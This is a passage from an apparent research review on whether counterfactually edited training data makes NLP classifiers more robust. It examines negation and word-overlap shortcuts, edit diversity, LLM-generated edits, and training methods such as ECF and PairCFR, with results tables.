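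Those cues resemble the ones in ordinary SNLI. A hypothesis-only network trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs correctly classified 53.2% of the pairs with revised hypotheses, against a baseline of 34.6%. A revised hypothesis keeps much of its original's wording, which should point to the old label, so the words that editors added must have outweighed the wording they kept.

The lists of inserted words fit this explanation. "Tall" is among the most frequent insertions in hypotheses only when the new label is neutral, and in SNLI itself 90% of the hypotheses containing "a tall" are neutral. Photo captions seldom mention height, so the original SNLI writers and the later editors apparently both added it as an easy way to make a claim that the caption leaves open.

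Rewriting only the premise, as in the LLM-synthesis paper, avoids this problem. It cut the share of contradictions among hypotheses containing "nobody is" from 100% to 50%. But premises can acquire cues too. One of the paper's examples turns a neutral pair into a contradiction by adding "alone" to the premise, and "alone" is also among the words human editors most often insert in premises to make that label change. One example and a word list don't establish a shortcut, but they suggest checking the words inserted in premises for one.

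### Two tests of the negation shortcut

To test whether models learn a skew in edited training data, Joshi and He compared RoBERTa models trained on edited data with models trained on equally many ordinary SNLI pairs. One test appends "and false is not true" to hypotheses from MNLI, which adds a negation without changing whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. The models trained on edited data scored 49.6%, and the others scored 57.5%. The second test used unaltered MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation word but which are not contradictions. The models trained on edited data scored 55.7% on these pairs, and the others scored 63.3%.

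Both gaps are at least three times the standard error expected from variation between training runs. But the models trained on edits were also almost 4 points worse on MNLI as a whole, so perhaps half of each gap is unrelated to negation. Another weakness is that the second test contains no contradictions, so a model that predicts contradiction too readily would do badly on it even if it had learned nothing about "not". Testing the same models on non-contradictions without negation would separate the two explanations.

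Huang and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Their models did equally well on MNLI whether they were trained on edited or ordinary data, but those trained on edited data did worse when "and false is not true" was added to the test examples. They also did worse than models trained on only the 1,700 unedited originals. A general weakness cannot explain this, because adding the revisions had improved accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs. On most of the other diagnostic tests, models trained on edited data did about as well as models trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

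Huang and colleagues only speculate that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. The label skew that Joshi and He later found makes this the most likely explanation, but neither team tested it directly by removing the negation edits and retraining the model.

Recent language models also have trouble with negation, but they give "not" too little weight, whereas a model with the inference shortcut gives it too much. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that models repeated their original answer to a negated question in 37–71% of cases, for example by answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

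### Word overlap and a test that is too hard

Inference models also tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats the words of the premise. Joshi and He examined pairs in which more than 90% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise, and found a larger share of entailments in the edited data than in the original data.

Minimal editing may produce this skew almost automatically. In a hypothesis of ten words or fewer, one word that isn't in the premise lowers the overlap to 90% or less. An editor who creates a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" therefore usually removes the pair from the high-overlap group. An editor who creates an entailment often deletes an unsupported detail from the hypothesis or adds it to the premise, and either change raises the overlap.

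The usual test for this shortcut is HANS, which Tom McCoy and colleagues published in 2019. Its non-entailment half consists of pairs with high overlap where the hypothesis doesn't follow. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) discusses one such pair, in which a judge and a president advise a scientist in the premise and the scientist advises the judge in the hypothesis. HANS has only two labels, and as *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) explains, a prediction of either neutral or contradiction counts as non-entailment.

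Joshi and He report that models trained on ordinary and on edited data both scored below 10% on the non-entailment half of HANS, and Huang and colleagues report scores below 3%. These low scores show that the edits failed to remove the shortcut. They can't show whether the extra skew did any harm, because a model that always predicts entailment would score zero, which leaves hardly any room for a stronger shortcut to lower the score.

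Better training can raise these scores. Ravuru and Srivastava divide the non-entailment half of HANS into three parts, on which an ordinarily trained BERT scored 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3%. Their best method for reducing reliance on shortcuts raised these to 55.5%, 19.3% and 34.7% and kept accuracy on entailments above 97%. A milder test could detect smaller changes. Ordinary MNLI pairs with high overlap and no entailment would be a natural choice, since Joshi and He built one of their negation tests this way.

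### Sentences that turn on their structure

Fan and colleagues illustrate their results with five errors on complicated sentences, which are harder to classify. Their RoBERTa model trained on edited film reviews was more likely than the one trained on the originals to label a positive sentence negative.

One reviewer writes that a film is about right as it is, but would fail and perhaps explode if it tried to do more. Another praises an issue film so honest that "it doesn't feel like one". A third admits not knowing what the director Jean-Luc Godard is getting at, but says that his words and images don't have to add up to be mesmerising. The model trained on originals classified all three reviews as positive, each with a probability of at least 0.93, while the model trained on edits classified them as negative, with probabilities between 0.63 and 0.80.

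Fan and colleagues attribute these three cases to neglect of sentence structure, but a shortcut would explain them equally well. The sentences contain "fail", "doesn't" and "don't", and a model that has learned to treat such words as negative would misread them. Editors often removed "never" and "nothing" when they made a review positive, which could have strengthened the shortcut.

In the other two cases, the model gave the wrong label a probability of only 0.51 and 0.52, and in one of them it mistook a negative sentence for a positive one. Measuring how common such errors are would require sorting all the test sentences by structure and comparing the two models' error rates on each structure.

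### Core words without their context

Edits can also make a model rely too heavily on a relevant word. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, found that 79% of the edits in a sexism dataset changed a gendered word. One editor made a tweet non-sexist by changing its claim that women should not commentate on sport into the same claim about AI. Every edit in this dataset turned a sexist text into a non-sexist one, so the edits often removed gendered words along with the sexist label. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, then tested models on tweets from another source that all contained gendered words. After training on edits, BERT wrongly flagged 37% of the harmless tweets as sexist, up from 16%, but missed 33% of the sexist ones, down from 64%. The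 model may simply have become more likely to flag any tweet, although on tweets from the original source false alarms rose by more than misses fell. For hate speech, training on edits raised BERT's false-alarm rate on tweets from 36% to 43% but lowered it from 24% to 8% on HateCheck, a set of purpose-written test cases. Models trained only on edits to core words had the highest false-alarm rates on HateCheck, and mixing in other kinds of edit reduced them.

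### Neglected features, surviving shortcuts and new ones

These results involve three kinds of failure, and some of them fit more than one.

| Result | Likely failure | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy on edit types missing from training | Neglected feature | Most losses depend on the choice of baseline |
| Errors on sentences with complex structure | Neglected feature | Overweighted negative words would look the same |
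| Low accuracy on revised reviews after training on 19,000 originals and 1,700 revisions | Surviving shortcut | The effect on BERT is within chance |
| Scores under 10% on the non-entailment half of HANS | Surviving shortcut | The test cannot show whether edits made it stronger |
| Hypothesis-only accuracy of 44.0% after training on edits | Old shortcut that editors wrote back in | No one has tested which words are responsible |
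| Lower accuracy on hypotheses with added negation | Existing shortcut that edits strengthened | No one has retrained without the negation edits |
| More false alarms on harmless tweets with gendered words | New or stronger shortcut | The model may flag more tweets of every kind |

If a shortcut survives because too few original examples have an edited counterpart, editing more of the originals should weaken it. But this could also strengthen the link between "not" and contradiction, because the additional edits would repeat the editors' habits.

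## Whether more varied edits give more robust models

If models neglect features because annotators edit narrowly, more varied edits should reduce the neglect. Joshi and He's linear model gives a rough estimate of the effect. The worked example, in which label-relevant features and shortcuts carry equal evidence, can be extended by splitting the label-relevant features into five equally strong groups. On data where the shortcuts are uninformative, a classifier trained without edits is 76.0% accurate. Accuracy falls to 67.3% if every revision changes the same group, and rises to 82.3% if each revision changes one group and editors pick all five equally often. Edits that change all five groups at once give 84.1%.

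With the varied edits, every label-relevant feature keeps a fifth of its correlation with the label, and the shortcuts keep none. The shortcuts still get a negative weight, 0.4 times the size of the weight on a label-relevant feature with the same mean, because subtracting them cancels some of the misleading evidence from the four groups that each edit leaves unchanged. This lowers accuracy to 71.1% where the shortcuts work as they did in training, which is still higher than the accuracy from always editing the same group.

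This calculation changes only the mixture of edits and keeps each edit as small as before. The edits in the published studies also differ from ordinary human ones in size, number and label accuracy, and language models wrote most of them.

### Showing annotators other sentences

Dixit and colleagues tried to make people's edits more varied. They drew 200 sentence pairs at random from MNLI's validation data and asked annotators to turn each entailment into a contradiction, or the reverse, by making few changes to the hypothesis. In one condition, annotators saw only the pair. In the other, they also saw three sentences that a search system had picked as likely to suggest the opposite label, and could borrow words from them.

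An example in the instructions shows how this might help. The hypothesis is that you are responsible for your actions regardless of age, and one of the three sentences mentions weighing yourself 20 times a day. The suggested edit reuses the number to say that people are accountable only if they are over 20. An editor who hadn't seen that sentence might just have written "not responsible".

Annotators who saw the extra sentences changed more of the text. Their average edit distance was 0.765, against 0.484 for the others, and their self-BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences, was 0.092, against 0.313. Dixit and colleagues treat the lower self-BLEU as a sign of diversity. But their score for film reviews compared each edit with its own original. If this one does too, it only measures the size of the edits again, and 200 large edits could score low while all following one pattern.

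Dixit and colleagues report that people used negations and antonyms less after seeing the extra sentences, but they give examples rather than counts, so the size of the decline is also unclear. One hypothesis reads "You rarely call on the phone, nor webcam". The annotator who saw only the pair changed it to "You always call or webcam", while the one who also saw the extra sentences wrote "You run up a big bill on your phone calling me!" Both groups had instructions not to rely on negation or antonyms, so any decline was in addition to the instructions' effect.

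The two groups also differed in background, because crowd workers did poor work with the extra sentences. The researchers recruited computer science graduate students for that condition and kept crowd workers for the other. The students might have written more inventive edits even without the extra sentences. Nobody trained a model on either set of edits, so the study doesn't test whether more varied human edits improve robustness.

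### Retrieving text before editing

CORE starts with the same search system, then uses a language model in place of the human editor. Two BERT encoders turn texts into lists of numbers. Training moves an original's numbers closer to those of a text with a different label, such as its human revision, and further from those of a paraphrase. For film reviews, the system learned from the 1,700 revisions that Kaushik and colleagues had collected. The trained system searches about 8 million sentences from Amazon film reviews, Yelp and IMDb.

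GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, receives the original, keywords from the retrieved sentences, a few worked examples and instructions modelled on those given to human editors. For the hypothesis "My taxes are $135", GPT-3 on its own wrote "My taxes are not $135". With keywords from a sentence about someone who "spent over $2,000 on a computer", it wrote "My taxes are probably over $135".

Dixit and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a 2020 model related to BERT, on the full IMDb training set plus about 1,700 additional texts of one kind. SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews, Sentiment140 contains tweets, and the contrast sets contain IMDb test reviews that experts revised to change the label.

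| Texts added to IMDb | SST-2 | Sentiment140 | Yelp | Contrast sets | Crowd-revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 75.3 | 90.0 | 81.4 | 83.8 |
| Human edits | 88.2 | 75.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| GPT-3 edits, no retrieval | 88.4 | 75.9 | 92.3 | 83.4 | 86.2 |
| Retrieved sentences, unedited | 88.3 | 74.1 | 91.2 | 79.3 | 80.9 |
| CORE edits | 90.8 | 78.1 | 92.0 | 84.6 | 86.4 |

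Models trained on CORE's edits scored higher than models trained on human edits on the three tests from other sources, but about two points lower on the two tests of revised reviews. Human edits have an advantage on those two tests because people also wrote the test revisions. The amount of added data was the same throughout, so it does not explain the differences.

Comparing CORE with GPT-3 without retrieval helps explain CORE's lead over human edits. On Yelp, GPT-3's edits without retrieval did about as well as CORE's, so the whole gain could come from using GPT-3 as the editor. On SST-2 and Sentiment140, GPT-3 without retrieval only matched the human editors, and the lead of more than two points appeared once retrieval was added.

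Retrieval may have helped there by making the edits more varied, but it also made them larger and brought in language from other reviews. The average edit distance was 0.506 for CORE's film reviews, against 0.156 for human edits. Accuracy on SST-2 also depends strongly on things that have little to do with editing. Unedited retrieved sentences raised it as much as human edits did, while the same number of randomly chosen Amazon film reviews lowered it to 73.2%.

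Dixit and colleagues also cite weaker links between single words and labels as evidence of diversity. They measured each link with a z-score, which is higher when a word's association with one label is less likely to be due to chance. The score for "great" was 19.4 with human edits and 11.2 with CORE's, and the scores for "bad" were 16.9 and 10.5.

But when they checked a sample of CORE's film-review edits, 41% had the wrong label, and errors at that rate could weaken the links between words and labels by about as much. If 41% of the revisions are mislabeled at random, a word's link with the label among the revisions falls to 1 − 2 × 0.41, or 18%, of its strength. In a set that is half originals and half revisions, the link falls to 59% of its strength. The z-scores for "great" and "bad" fell to 57% and 62%.

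For inference, CORE's edits raised accuracy on HANS, which tests for the word-overlap shortcut, from 68.2% to 72.6%. GPT-3's unaided edits lowered it to 64.4%. On the other inference tests from outside MNLI, CORE's edits changed accuracy by at most two points.

Of GPT-3's unaided edits, 15% changed a negation and 23% replaced words. With retrieval, these shares fell to 7% and 12%. The drop in negation edits could explain part of the HANS result. If "not" marks most of the contradictions that otherwise repeat the premise, a model may take its absence as a sign of entailment, and HANS pairs rarely contain the word.

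The benefit depends on which outside text GPT-3 receives, not just on unfamiliar words. When Dixit and colleagues replaced their search system with one that looks for shared words, accuracy on HANS dropped to 60.5%, even though GPT-3 still received outside text. They did not report how varied the resulting edits were, so it is unclear why the choice of text matters.

### Dropping the demand for small edits

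In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) abandoned minimal editing. Their system picks out the things a review sentence mentions, such as "film" or "source material", by linking its words to ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts. A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned only on positive or only on negative sentences then writes a new sentence that must mention the same things. One variant keeps the original's first word, and the other keeps its longest neutral-sounding opening.

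One original begins with the writer having to rent a Dreamcast games console and ends with "I can't wait to buy it for PS2". The second variant keeps the opening but ends with "i can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox". An older method that swaps words for their antonyms changed "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately" but left the verdict positive.

The researchers trained RoBERTa on 8,173 sentences from IMDb reviews and added 2,203 edited sentences from each source. The table gives averages over 30 training runs.

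| Sentences added | SST-2 | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon | Contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 | 86.9 |
| Human edits | 91.0 | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 | 92.8 |
| Loose edits, first word kept | 92.1 | 78.9 | 94.9 | 91.8 | 88.2 |
| Loose edits, neutral opening kept | 92.0 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

Classifiers trained on the loose edits scored about a point higher on SST-2 than those trained on the human edits, and less than half a point higher on Yelp. They tied on Amazon and scored lower on Twitter and the contrast sets. The SST-2 result is doubtful because Howard and colleagues had fine-tuned the generator on SST-2 sentences, including those in the test set. They think it unlikely that the classifier saw the test sentences directly, but wording from those sentences could still have reached it through the generated text.

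Adding more human edits lowered accuracy on some test sets, which is a stronger sign that the edits are narrow. With all 8,506 human-edited sentences instead of 2,203, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 89.7% on SST-2 and from 94.5% to 93.9% on Yelp. But it rose on the contrast sets and on Twitter, so the extra edits did not simply reduce robustness. A larger set of loose edits that kept the first word raised accuracy slightly on SST-2, Yelp and Amazon but lowered it on Twitter.

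The loose edits often failed to change the sentiment. In a blind check of 50 sentences from each variant, 46% of the sentences with a neutral opening and 40% of those that kept only the first word had the intended label. The researchers counted many ungrammatical sentences as failures. Two earlier automatic methods that make small changes did worse, at 24% and 28%.

The loose edits were also not clearly more varied than the human edits. Distinct-2, the number of different two-word sequences relative to the amount of text, was 0.49 for human edits, 0.45 for loose edits with a neutral opening and 0.38 for loose edits that kept only the first word. These figures depend on how much text each set contains, but they don't support the idea that larger edits produce a more varied dataset.

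### How large an edit should be

Large edits are less effective at removing shortcuts, because words such as "horror" have to stay in the text when the label changes. A writer who composes a new positive sentence may replace "horror" with a mention of romance, which restores the old correlation between genre and label. In the linear model, if half of the revisions replace a shortcut with whatever usually accompanies the new label, the shortcut keeps half of its correlation. If every revision does so, it keeps all of its correlation, as in an ordinary training set.

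Looser editing also changes more of the label-relevant features, so it reduces neglect while restoring the shortcuts. Which effect is larger depends on the text. Howard and colleagues tested this by generating several loose versions of each sentence and training on either the closest or the most distant ones. The closest versions gave better results on the contrast sets (89.3% against 88.4%), Twitter (77.7% against 77.0%) and Amazon (92.0% against 91.5%), with almost no difference on Yelp. These differences are small but consistent with another of their tests, in which removing the requirement to mention the same things lowered accuracy on every test except ordinary IMDb reviews.

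They conclude that the best edits are somewhat larger than minimal ones. This may hold for individual edits, but it leaves out the possibility of small edits that differ from one another.

### Choosing the kinds of edit

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) fine-tunes GPT-2 on pairs of similar sentences so that a user can request one of eight types of edit, such as a negation, a changed number word or a swap of two phrases, and can mark where it should go. People then label the generated sentences instead of writing them, which takes about 70% less effort. The system selects edits whose words, type and grammatical structure differ most from those already chosen, so that annotators don't see the same change repeatedly.

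For sentiment, the researchers compared RoBERTa trained on 4,000 original sentences and 2,000 edited ones with RoBERTa trained on 6,000 originals. The edits raised accuracy from 88.9% to 90.7% on one set of tweets, from 84.8% to 86.4% on another and from 92.2% to 94.0% on contrast sets. On Yelp and two sets of film reviews, accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points or less. People checked every label, so these gains do not depend on noisy data.

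The training data also included edits that left the label unchanged, which Kaushik and colleagues' method does not produce. In the sets that Wu and colleagues built for testing, 40% to 63% of the edits kept their original label, depending on the task. By Gardner and colleagues' argument about single words, about half of the edits should keep their label. The mixture could therefore have contributed to the gains, regardless of how varied the edits were.

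A pilot study on natural language inference found that randomly chosen edits might be no better than the same amount of ordinary data. Wu and colleagues suspected that the system could not identify which changes mattered, so they directed it to particular patterns, such as changing prepositions ("His surfboard is beneath him" became "His surfboard is next to him"). With this guidance, the edits were at least as useful as human ones. A wide range of edit types was apparently not enough if the edits missed the features the model needed to learn.

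Dixit and colleagues compared the two systems on sentiment, with 4,000 SST-2 sentences and 2,000 edits from each system. CORE's edits were more varied, since Polyjuice used negation and word replacement about twice as often, but Polyjuice scored higher on the contrast sets, with 84.7% against 80.2%. The two were within two points of each other on SST-2 and the tests from other sources. Human labels probably account for much of Polyjuice's lead, and CORE's search system had not been trained on SST-2.

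Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, generated far more edits than they needed and filtered them. Their system splits a premise into short phrases, blanks out each in turn, and prompts GPT-3 to fill the gap so that the pair gets a new label. Automatic rules discard edits that repeat too much of the hypothesis or rely on negation words. A DeBERTa model already trained for inference then scores the remaining edits, and the system keeps those that greatly raise the probability of the new label.

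In a sample of 510 generated edits, people agreed with the intended label 83.1% of the time, compared with 82.6% for human edits. The generated edits overlapped much less in wording, with a Self-BLEU of 0.23 compared with 0.79 for the human edits. However, banning negation made it harder to turn an entailment into a contradiction. GPT-3 succeeded 78.5% of the time and human editors 86.4%. Chen and colleagues suggest that people did better because a simple trick such as adding "not" guarantees a contradiction.

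They added the edits to 100,000 SNLI pairs and trained RoBERTa-large. On one half of a difficult selection from MNLI, the model scored 80.5% with these edits, 79.0% with human edits and 78.0% with none. In the same order, the scores were 70.1%, 65.5% and 65.8% on HANS, and 77.0%, 71.3% and 69.5% on a set of tests with distracting or noisy text.

These are the largest gains over human edits in any of the inference studies, but DISCO added about 65,400 examples and the human data only 8,300. Quantity cannot fully explain the gains, because 75,000 DISCO examples alone gave better results than 549,000 ordinary SNLI pairs on eight of ten tests. The original pairs also differed, because Chen and colleagues chose ones that were ambiguous for an earlier model. Filtering the edits with a model also transferred some of that model's inference ability to the new model, because the filter determined which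 edits the new model was trained on.

### Edits from newer language models

Stronger language models could write varied edits cheaply, but several recent methods restrict what they may change. *SALAD* (2025) first finds the parts of speech whose removal most reduces a classifier's accuracy, then prompts a language model to make minimal changes to those words. This should yield edits that affect the label, but it also limits them to the kinds of words the classifier already uses, so features it doesn't use may stay unedited.

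Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, propose rejecting any edit above a fixed size and rewriting only the phrase or clause that expresses an opinion of one feature of a product. For example, "lasts all day" might become "drains quickly". The restriction has a good reason: if a sentence praises a laptop's battery and criticises its screen, changing the opinion of the battery must leave the opinion of the screen intact. But it also rules out edits that change an opinion from elsewhere in the sentence, such as adding a sarcastic remark at the end.

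The multilingual study *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* prompted a language model to make one type of edit, which was to identify influential words and replace them. Even so, inserting negation was one of four recurring kinds of error, and it often left the correct label unchanged. Another was returning the original text unedited, which happened in 6.7% of cases for topic classification and 2.1% for inference. The edits in English, German and Spanish were very similar, so translating the task into more European languages would add little variety. However, the study compared versions of the same original and did not measure how often an edit recurs across originals.

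Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, have a language model revise its edit until a BERT classifier changes its prediction. After each failure, the language model receives feedback, such as a list of the words that most affected the prediction or a written critique. The process stops at the first success, because further rounds changed more of the text and sometimes undid the change in prediction. Stopping there keeps edits small but also favours the edits the language model is most likely to produce.

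For film reviews, training on automatic edits worked almost as well as training on human edits. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the editor, the version that did best on ordinary reviews scored 93.1% on them and 90.1% on human-revised ones, compared with 92.7% and 91.3% for human edits. For natural language inference, automatic edits did much worse. Training on human edits to the hypothesis gave 58.4% on ordinary SNLI pairs and 57.0% on human-revised ones. The best automatic edits gave 44.1% and 36.9%, where guessing would give about a third.

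Wrong labels are a likely reason for this gap. An edit counts as a success when BERT's prediction changes, whether or not the correct answer has changed, and a shortcut such as the word "not" can mislead an inference model. Wang and colleagues also score edits for fluency and closeness to the original, but neither score would detect the same change repeated across a thousand pairs. The result therefore doesn't show whether the gap comes from narrow edits or incorrect ones.

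The best count of how often a model repeats the same kinds of edit is still from 2022, when negation and word replacement made up 38% of GPT-3's unaided edits to MNLI. Newer models may be capable of more varied edits, but a prompt that asks for the smallest change does little to encourage them.

### A comparison that would isolate variety

Four other differences could explain the gains in these studies.

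| Study | Amount of data | Label accuracy | Source of the edits | Size of the edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixit and colleagues, annotators | Same | Not reported | Students against crowd workers | Larger |
| Dixit and colleagues, CORE on reviews | Same | About 59% | GPT-3 and retrieved text | Larger |
| Howard and colleagues | Same in the main comparison | 40–46% | GPT-2 tuned on film-review sentences | Larger |
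| Wu and colleagues, sentiment | Same | Checked by people | GPT-2, with human labels | Small |
| Chen and colleagues | Eight times the human edits | About the same as human | GPT-3 and a filtering model | One phrase |

Joshi and He's test is still the best controlled. It added edit types while keeping the total number of edits fixed, and it used only human edits. Its weakness was that it started from insertions, the least useful type.

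A better comparison could start with a large pool of edits from one language model, such as the pool DISCO generates before filtering. People would check the labels and note which feature each edit changes, for example an action, a number, a colour or a place. Researchers would then draw one varied training set that covers all the features and several narrow sets that each cover only one or two. All the sets would have the same originals, number of edits, average edit distance and mix of label changes. Because one model would generate all the edits, its knowledge would be equally available to every set.

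The varied set should beat the best narrow set, not just the average one, because a single useful feature could otherwise account for its success. The tests should include pairs whose label depends on a feature that no training set covers. If varied edits help there too, the model has learned something more general than the features covered in training. A further training set of new examples, written by the same language model that made the edits, would show how much of any gain comes from that language model rather than from the editing.

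To measure the effect of noise, the researchers could repeat the training with the original, unchecked labels. If the varied edits lost their advantage, the problem would be the difficulty of labeling unusual edits correctly. DISCO's trouble with contradictions suggests that such edits are hard to label, because the edits that people and models repeat most are often those whose effect on the label is easiest to predict.

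## Whether better training can make up for narrow edits

Several methods keep the narrow edits and change how the model learns from them. Joshi and He's linear model implies a limit on what these methods can achieve. In fully paired data, an unedited label-relevant feature is indistinguishable from an unedited shortcut, so a training method that uses only this data cannot recover the feature without also recovering the shortcut. Separating them requires other information, such as what the model learned about language during pretraining.

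### The two penalties in ECF

Fan and colleagues designed a method called ECF, for "extract more complete causal features", to reverse the neglect they call myopia. ECF adds two penalties to the usual training loss.

The first comes from invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. The method needs several training sets, or environments, across which label-relevant features predict the label in the same way but shortcuts do not. The model should use only features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. Checking this directly takes a lot of computation, so researchers multiply the model's outputs by a number fixed at 1 and calculate how fast each environment's loss would change if that number changed. If larger or smaller outputs would reduce the loss in some environment, the classifier is not the best one there. The penalty is the sum of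 the squared rates of change. ECF treats the originals as one environment and the revised examples as the other.

To justify combining the two, Fan and colleagues consider mixing the weights of two classifiers, taking a share λ from one trained on originals and 1 − λ from one trained on pairs. Edited features keep their full weight, but unedited features and shortcuts keep only λ times their weight in the first classifier, because the second gives them no weight. The best λ is the unedited features' share of the combined evidence from unedited features and shortcuts.

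In the linear model's worked example, where edits cover half of the label-relevant evidence, the best λ is 1/3. When shortcuts are uninformative, the mixture is 79.3% accurate, compared with 76.0% for either classifier alone and 84.1% after complete edits. The mixture does better than either classifier because a little weight on the unedited features raises accuracy more than the same weight on uninformative shortcuts lowers it. If the shortcuts reverse, the mixture's accuracy drops to 65.8%, while the classifier trained on pairs stays at 76.0%.

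In the linear model, revising about 22% of the originals and leaving the rest unpaired gives weights in exactly the same proportions, without needing a penalty. Fan and colleagues did not compare ECF with such a baseline.

The invariance penalty doesn't produce the mixture either. In the linear model, ordinary training on fully paired data already produces a classifier that uses only edited features. Those features predict the label equally well in both environments, so the classifier's penalty is zero and adding the penalty to training doesn't change the classifier.

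Real edits are messier, but theory gives little reason to expect better results from them. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, in a linear setting, the method reliably excludes shortcuts only if there are more environments than dimensions of shortcut features. ECF has two environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructs a case where the easy-to-compute check makes a model rely on a shortcut more than ordinary training does.

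ECF's second penalty compares the two texts in each pair. A classifier's last layer has a vector (a list of numbers) for each label and scores a text by comparing the text's vector with the label's. Fan and colleagues split the text's vector into a part parallel to the label's vector, which determines the score, and a perpendicular part, which doesn't affect it. The penalty is the squared distance between the perpendicular parts of the original and the revision. They use these parts as a stand-in for shortcuts, which an edit should leave unchanged but may alter by accident. The penalty could keep a model from relying on these accidental changes. But it doesn't push the model to use unedited features more, because those features are already the same in both texts.

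### ECF's gains

With human edits, ECF raised average accuracy on out-of-distribution tests for all three models. The BiLSTM is a small recurrent network.

| Model | Sentiment, ordinary training | Sentiment, ECF | MNLI, ordinary training | MNLI, ECF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 70.6 | 74.3 | 34.7 | 36.2 |
| BERT | 88.4 | 90.1 | 63.5 | 64.7 |
| RoBERTa | 91.6 | 93.0 | 71.0 | 72.7 |

The gains are 3.7, 1.7 and 1.4 points on sentiment and 1.5, 1.2 and 1.7 on MNLI. They fit the idea that ECF recovers neglected features, but two results fit it less well. The BiLSTM was close to guessing on MNLI with or without ECF. On sentiment, BERT gained 2.9 points on Amazon reviews and RoBERTa gained 0.3, while on the film-review sentences of SST-2 BERT gained 0.2 and RoBERTa gained 4.1. If both models had recovered the same features, they should have improved on similar datasets.

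Fan and colleagues report one accuracy per test and no spread across training runs. In their shorter conference paper, they report the same 90.1% for BERT with ECF but 89.0% without it, which reduces the gain to 1.1 points. In that comparison, ECF lowered BERT's accuracy on SST-2 from 86.9% to 84.9%.

The largest gains, up to 5.9 points, came with automatically generated edits, which are probably narrower than human ones. But on these datasets ECF lowered the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa on edited test reviews every time. In one case, BERT's accuracy rose from 55.1% to 80.4% on original reviews and fell from 72.1% to 63.8% on edited ones. This pattern would appear if the model had moved back towards the one trained on original reviews, and it would then regain shortcuts along with anything useful.

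The model trained with ECF also correctly classified all five complicated sentences that the model trained on edits had misclassified, though it gave one correct label a probability of only 0.52. Fan and colleagues had picked these sentences from that second model's errors, so training it again without ECF might have corrected some of them too.

The invariance penalty may help for reasons unrelated to unedited features. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) found that, on an image task, a stronger penalty made models' confidence match their accuracy better on new data. On three other image datasets, it barely changed average accuracy (78.1% against 77.4%).

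No experiment measures whether ECF recovers unedited features. A direct test would be to train on Joshi and He's insertion-only training set with and without the penalties, then compare accuracy on numbers and negation.

### Supervising the gradient

Ordinary training shuffles the examples, so the model gets no information about which revision belongs to which original. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel, 2020) uses this pairing as a training signal. The method represents each text as a vector and treats the difference between the vectors of an original and its revision as the direction of the edit. The model's gradient is the direction in which its output changes fastest. Training adds a penalty equal to 1 minus the cosine of the angle between these two directions, so the penalty is zero when they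 point the same way.

If models trained on edits were weak mainly because they neglect features that the editor left alone, this penalty should make them worse. An edit has no component along those features, so in the linear model the penalty is smallest when their weights are zero.

With simple models, gradient supervision raised accuracy from 80.8% to 81.6% on Amazon reviews, from 63.1% to 65.4% on Twitter and from 87.4% to 88.8% on Yelp. On MNLI, adding edited data had lowered accuracy from 46.0% to 42.4%, and gradient supervision raised it to 46.8%.

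As a control, Teney and colleagues applied the penalty to random pairs of texts. On sentiment, the model fell to about chance on most tests. On MNLI, it still reached 45.7%, so three-quarters of the gain on MNLI did not depend on the correct pairing. The penalty may have worked there mostly as a general restraint on a model with little training data. The neglect account is still consistent with this result if a model learns about different features from different edits, because a network's gradient can vary from text to text in a way that a linear classifier's cannot.

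### Contrasting the pairs

PairCFR, a method from Qiu and colleagues, puts each original in the same training batch as its revisions and adds a contrastive loss, which pulls together the representations of texts with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. A model can separate an original from its own revision using only the edited features, but unrelated texts with another label differ from the original in many other features too. Qiu and colleagues expect that training the model to separate these texts as well will lead it to use more features.

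The mathematical argument establishes that every feature enters the calculation of the weight updates, but this doesn't mean training raises every feature's weight. In fully paired data with two labels, an unedited feature still doesn't help separate the labels.

They also reran the rival methods on the same human edits, with ten training runs for sentiment and seven for inference. In the table, sentiment is the average over Amazon, Yelp, Twitter and SST-2, and negation is the test with an irrelevant negation added to MNLI pairs. All methods used the same number of training examples.

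| Training data and method | Sentiment, BERT | Sentiment, RoBERTa | MNLI, BERT | MNLI, RoBERTa | Negation, BERT | Negation, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, ordinary | 85.4 | 87.1 | 58.4 | 70.8 | 41.0 | 52.5 |
| No edits, contrastive | 85.8 | 89.3 | 58.2 | 71.5 | 43.1 | 56.9 |
| Edits, ordinary | 86.3 | 87.6 | 59.7 | 70.6 | 35.4 | 45.8 |
| Edits, gradient supervision | 86.6 | 88.1 | 61.2 | 71.4 | 33.8 | 51.4 |
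| Edits, ECF | 86.3 | 89.0 | 60.1 | 70.8 | 42.4 | 51.7 |
| Edits, PairCFR | 87.7 | 89.9 | 61.4 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 55.2 |

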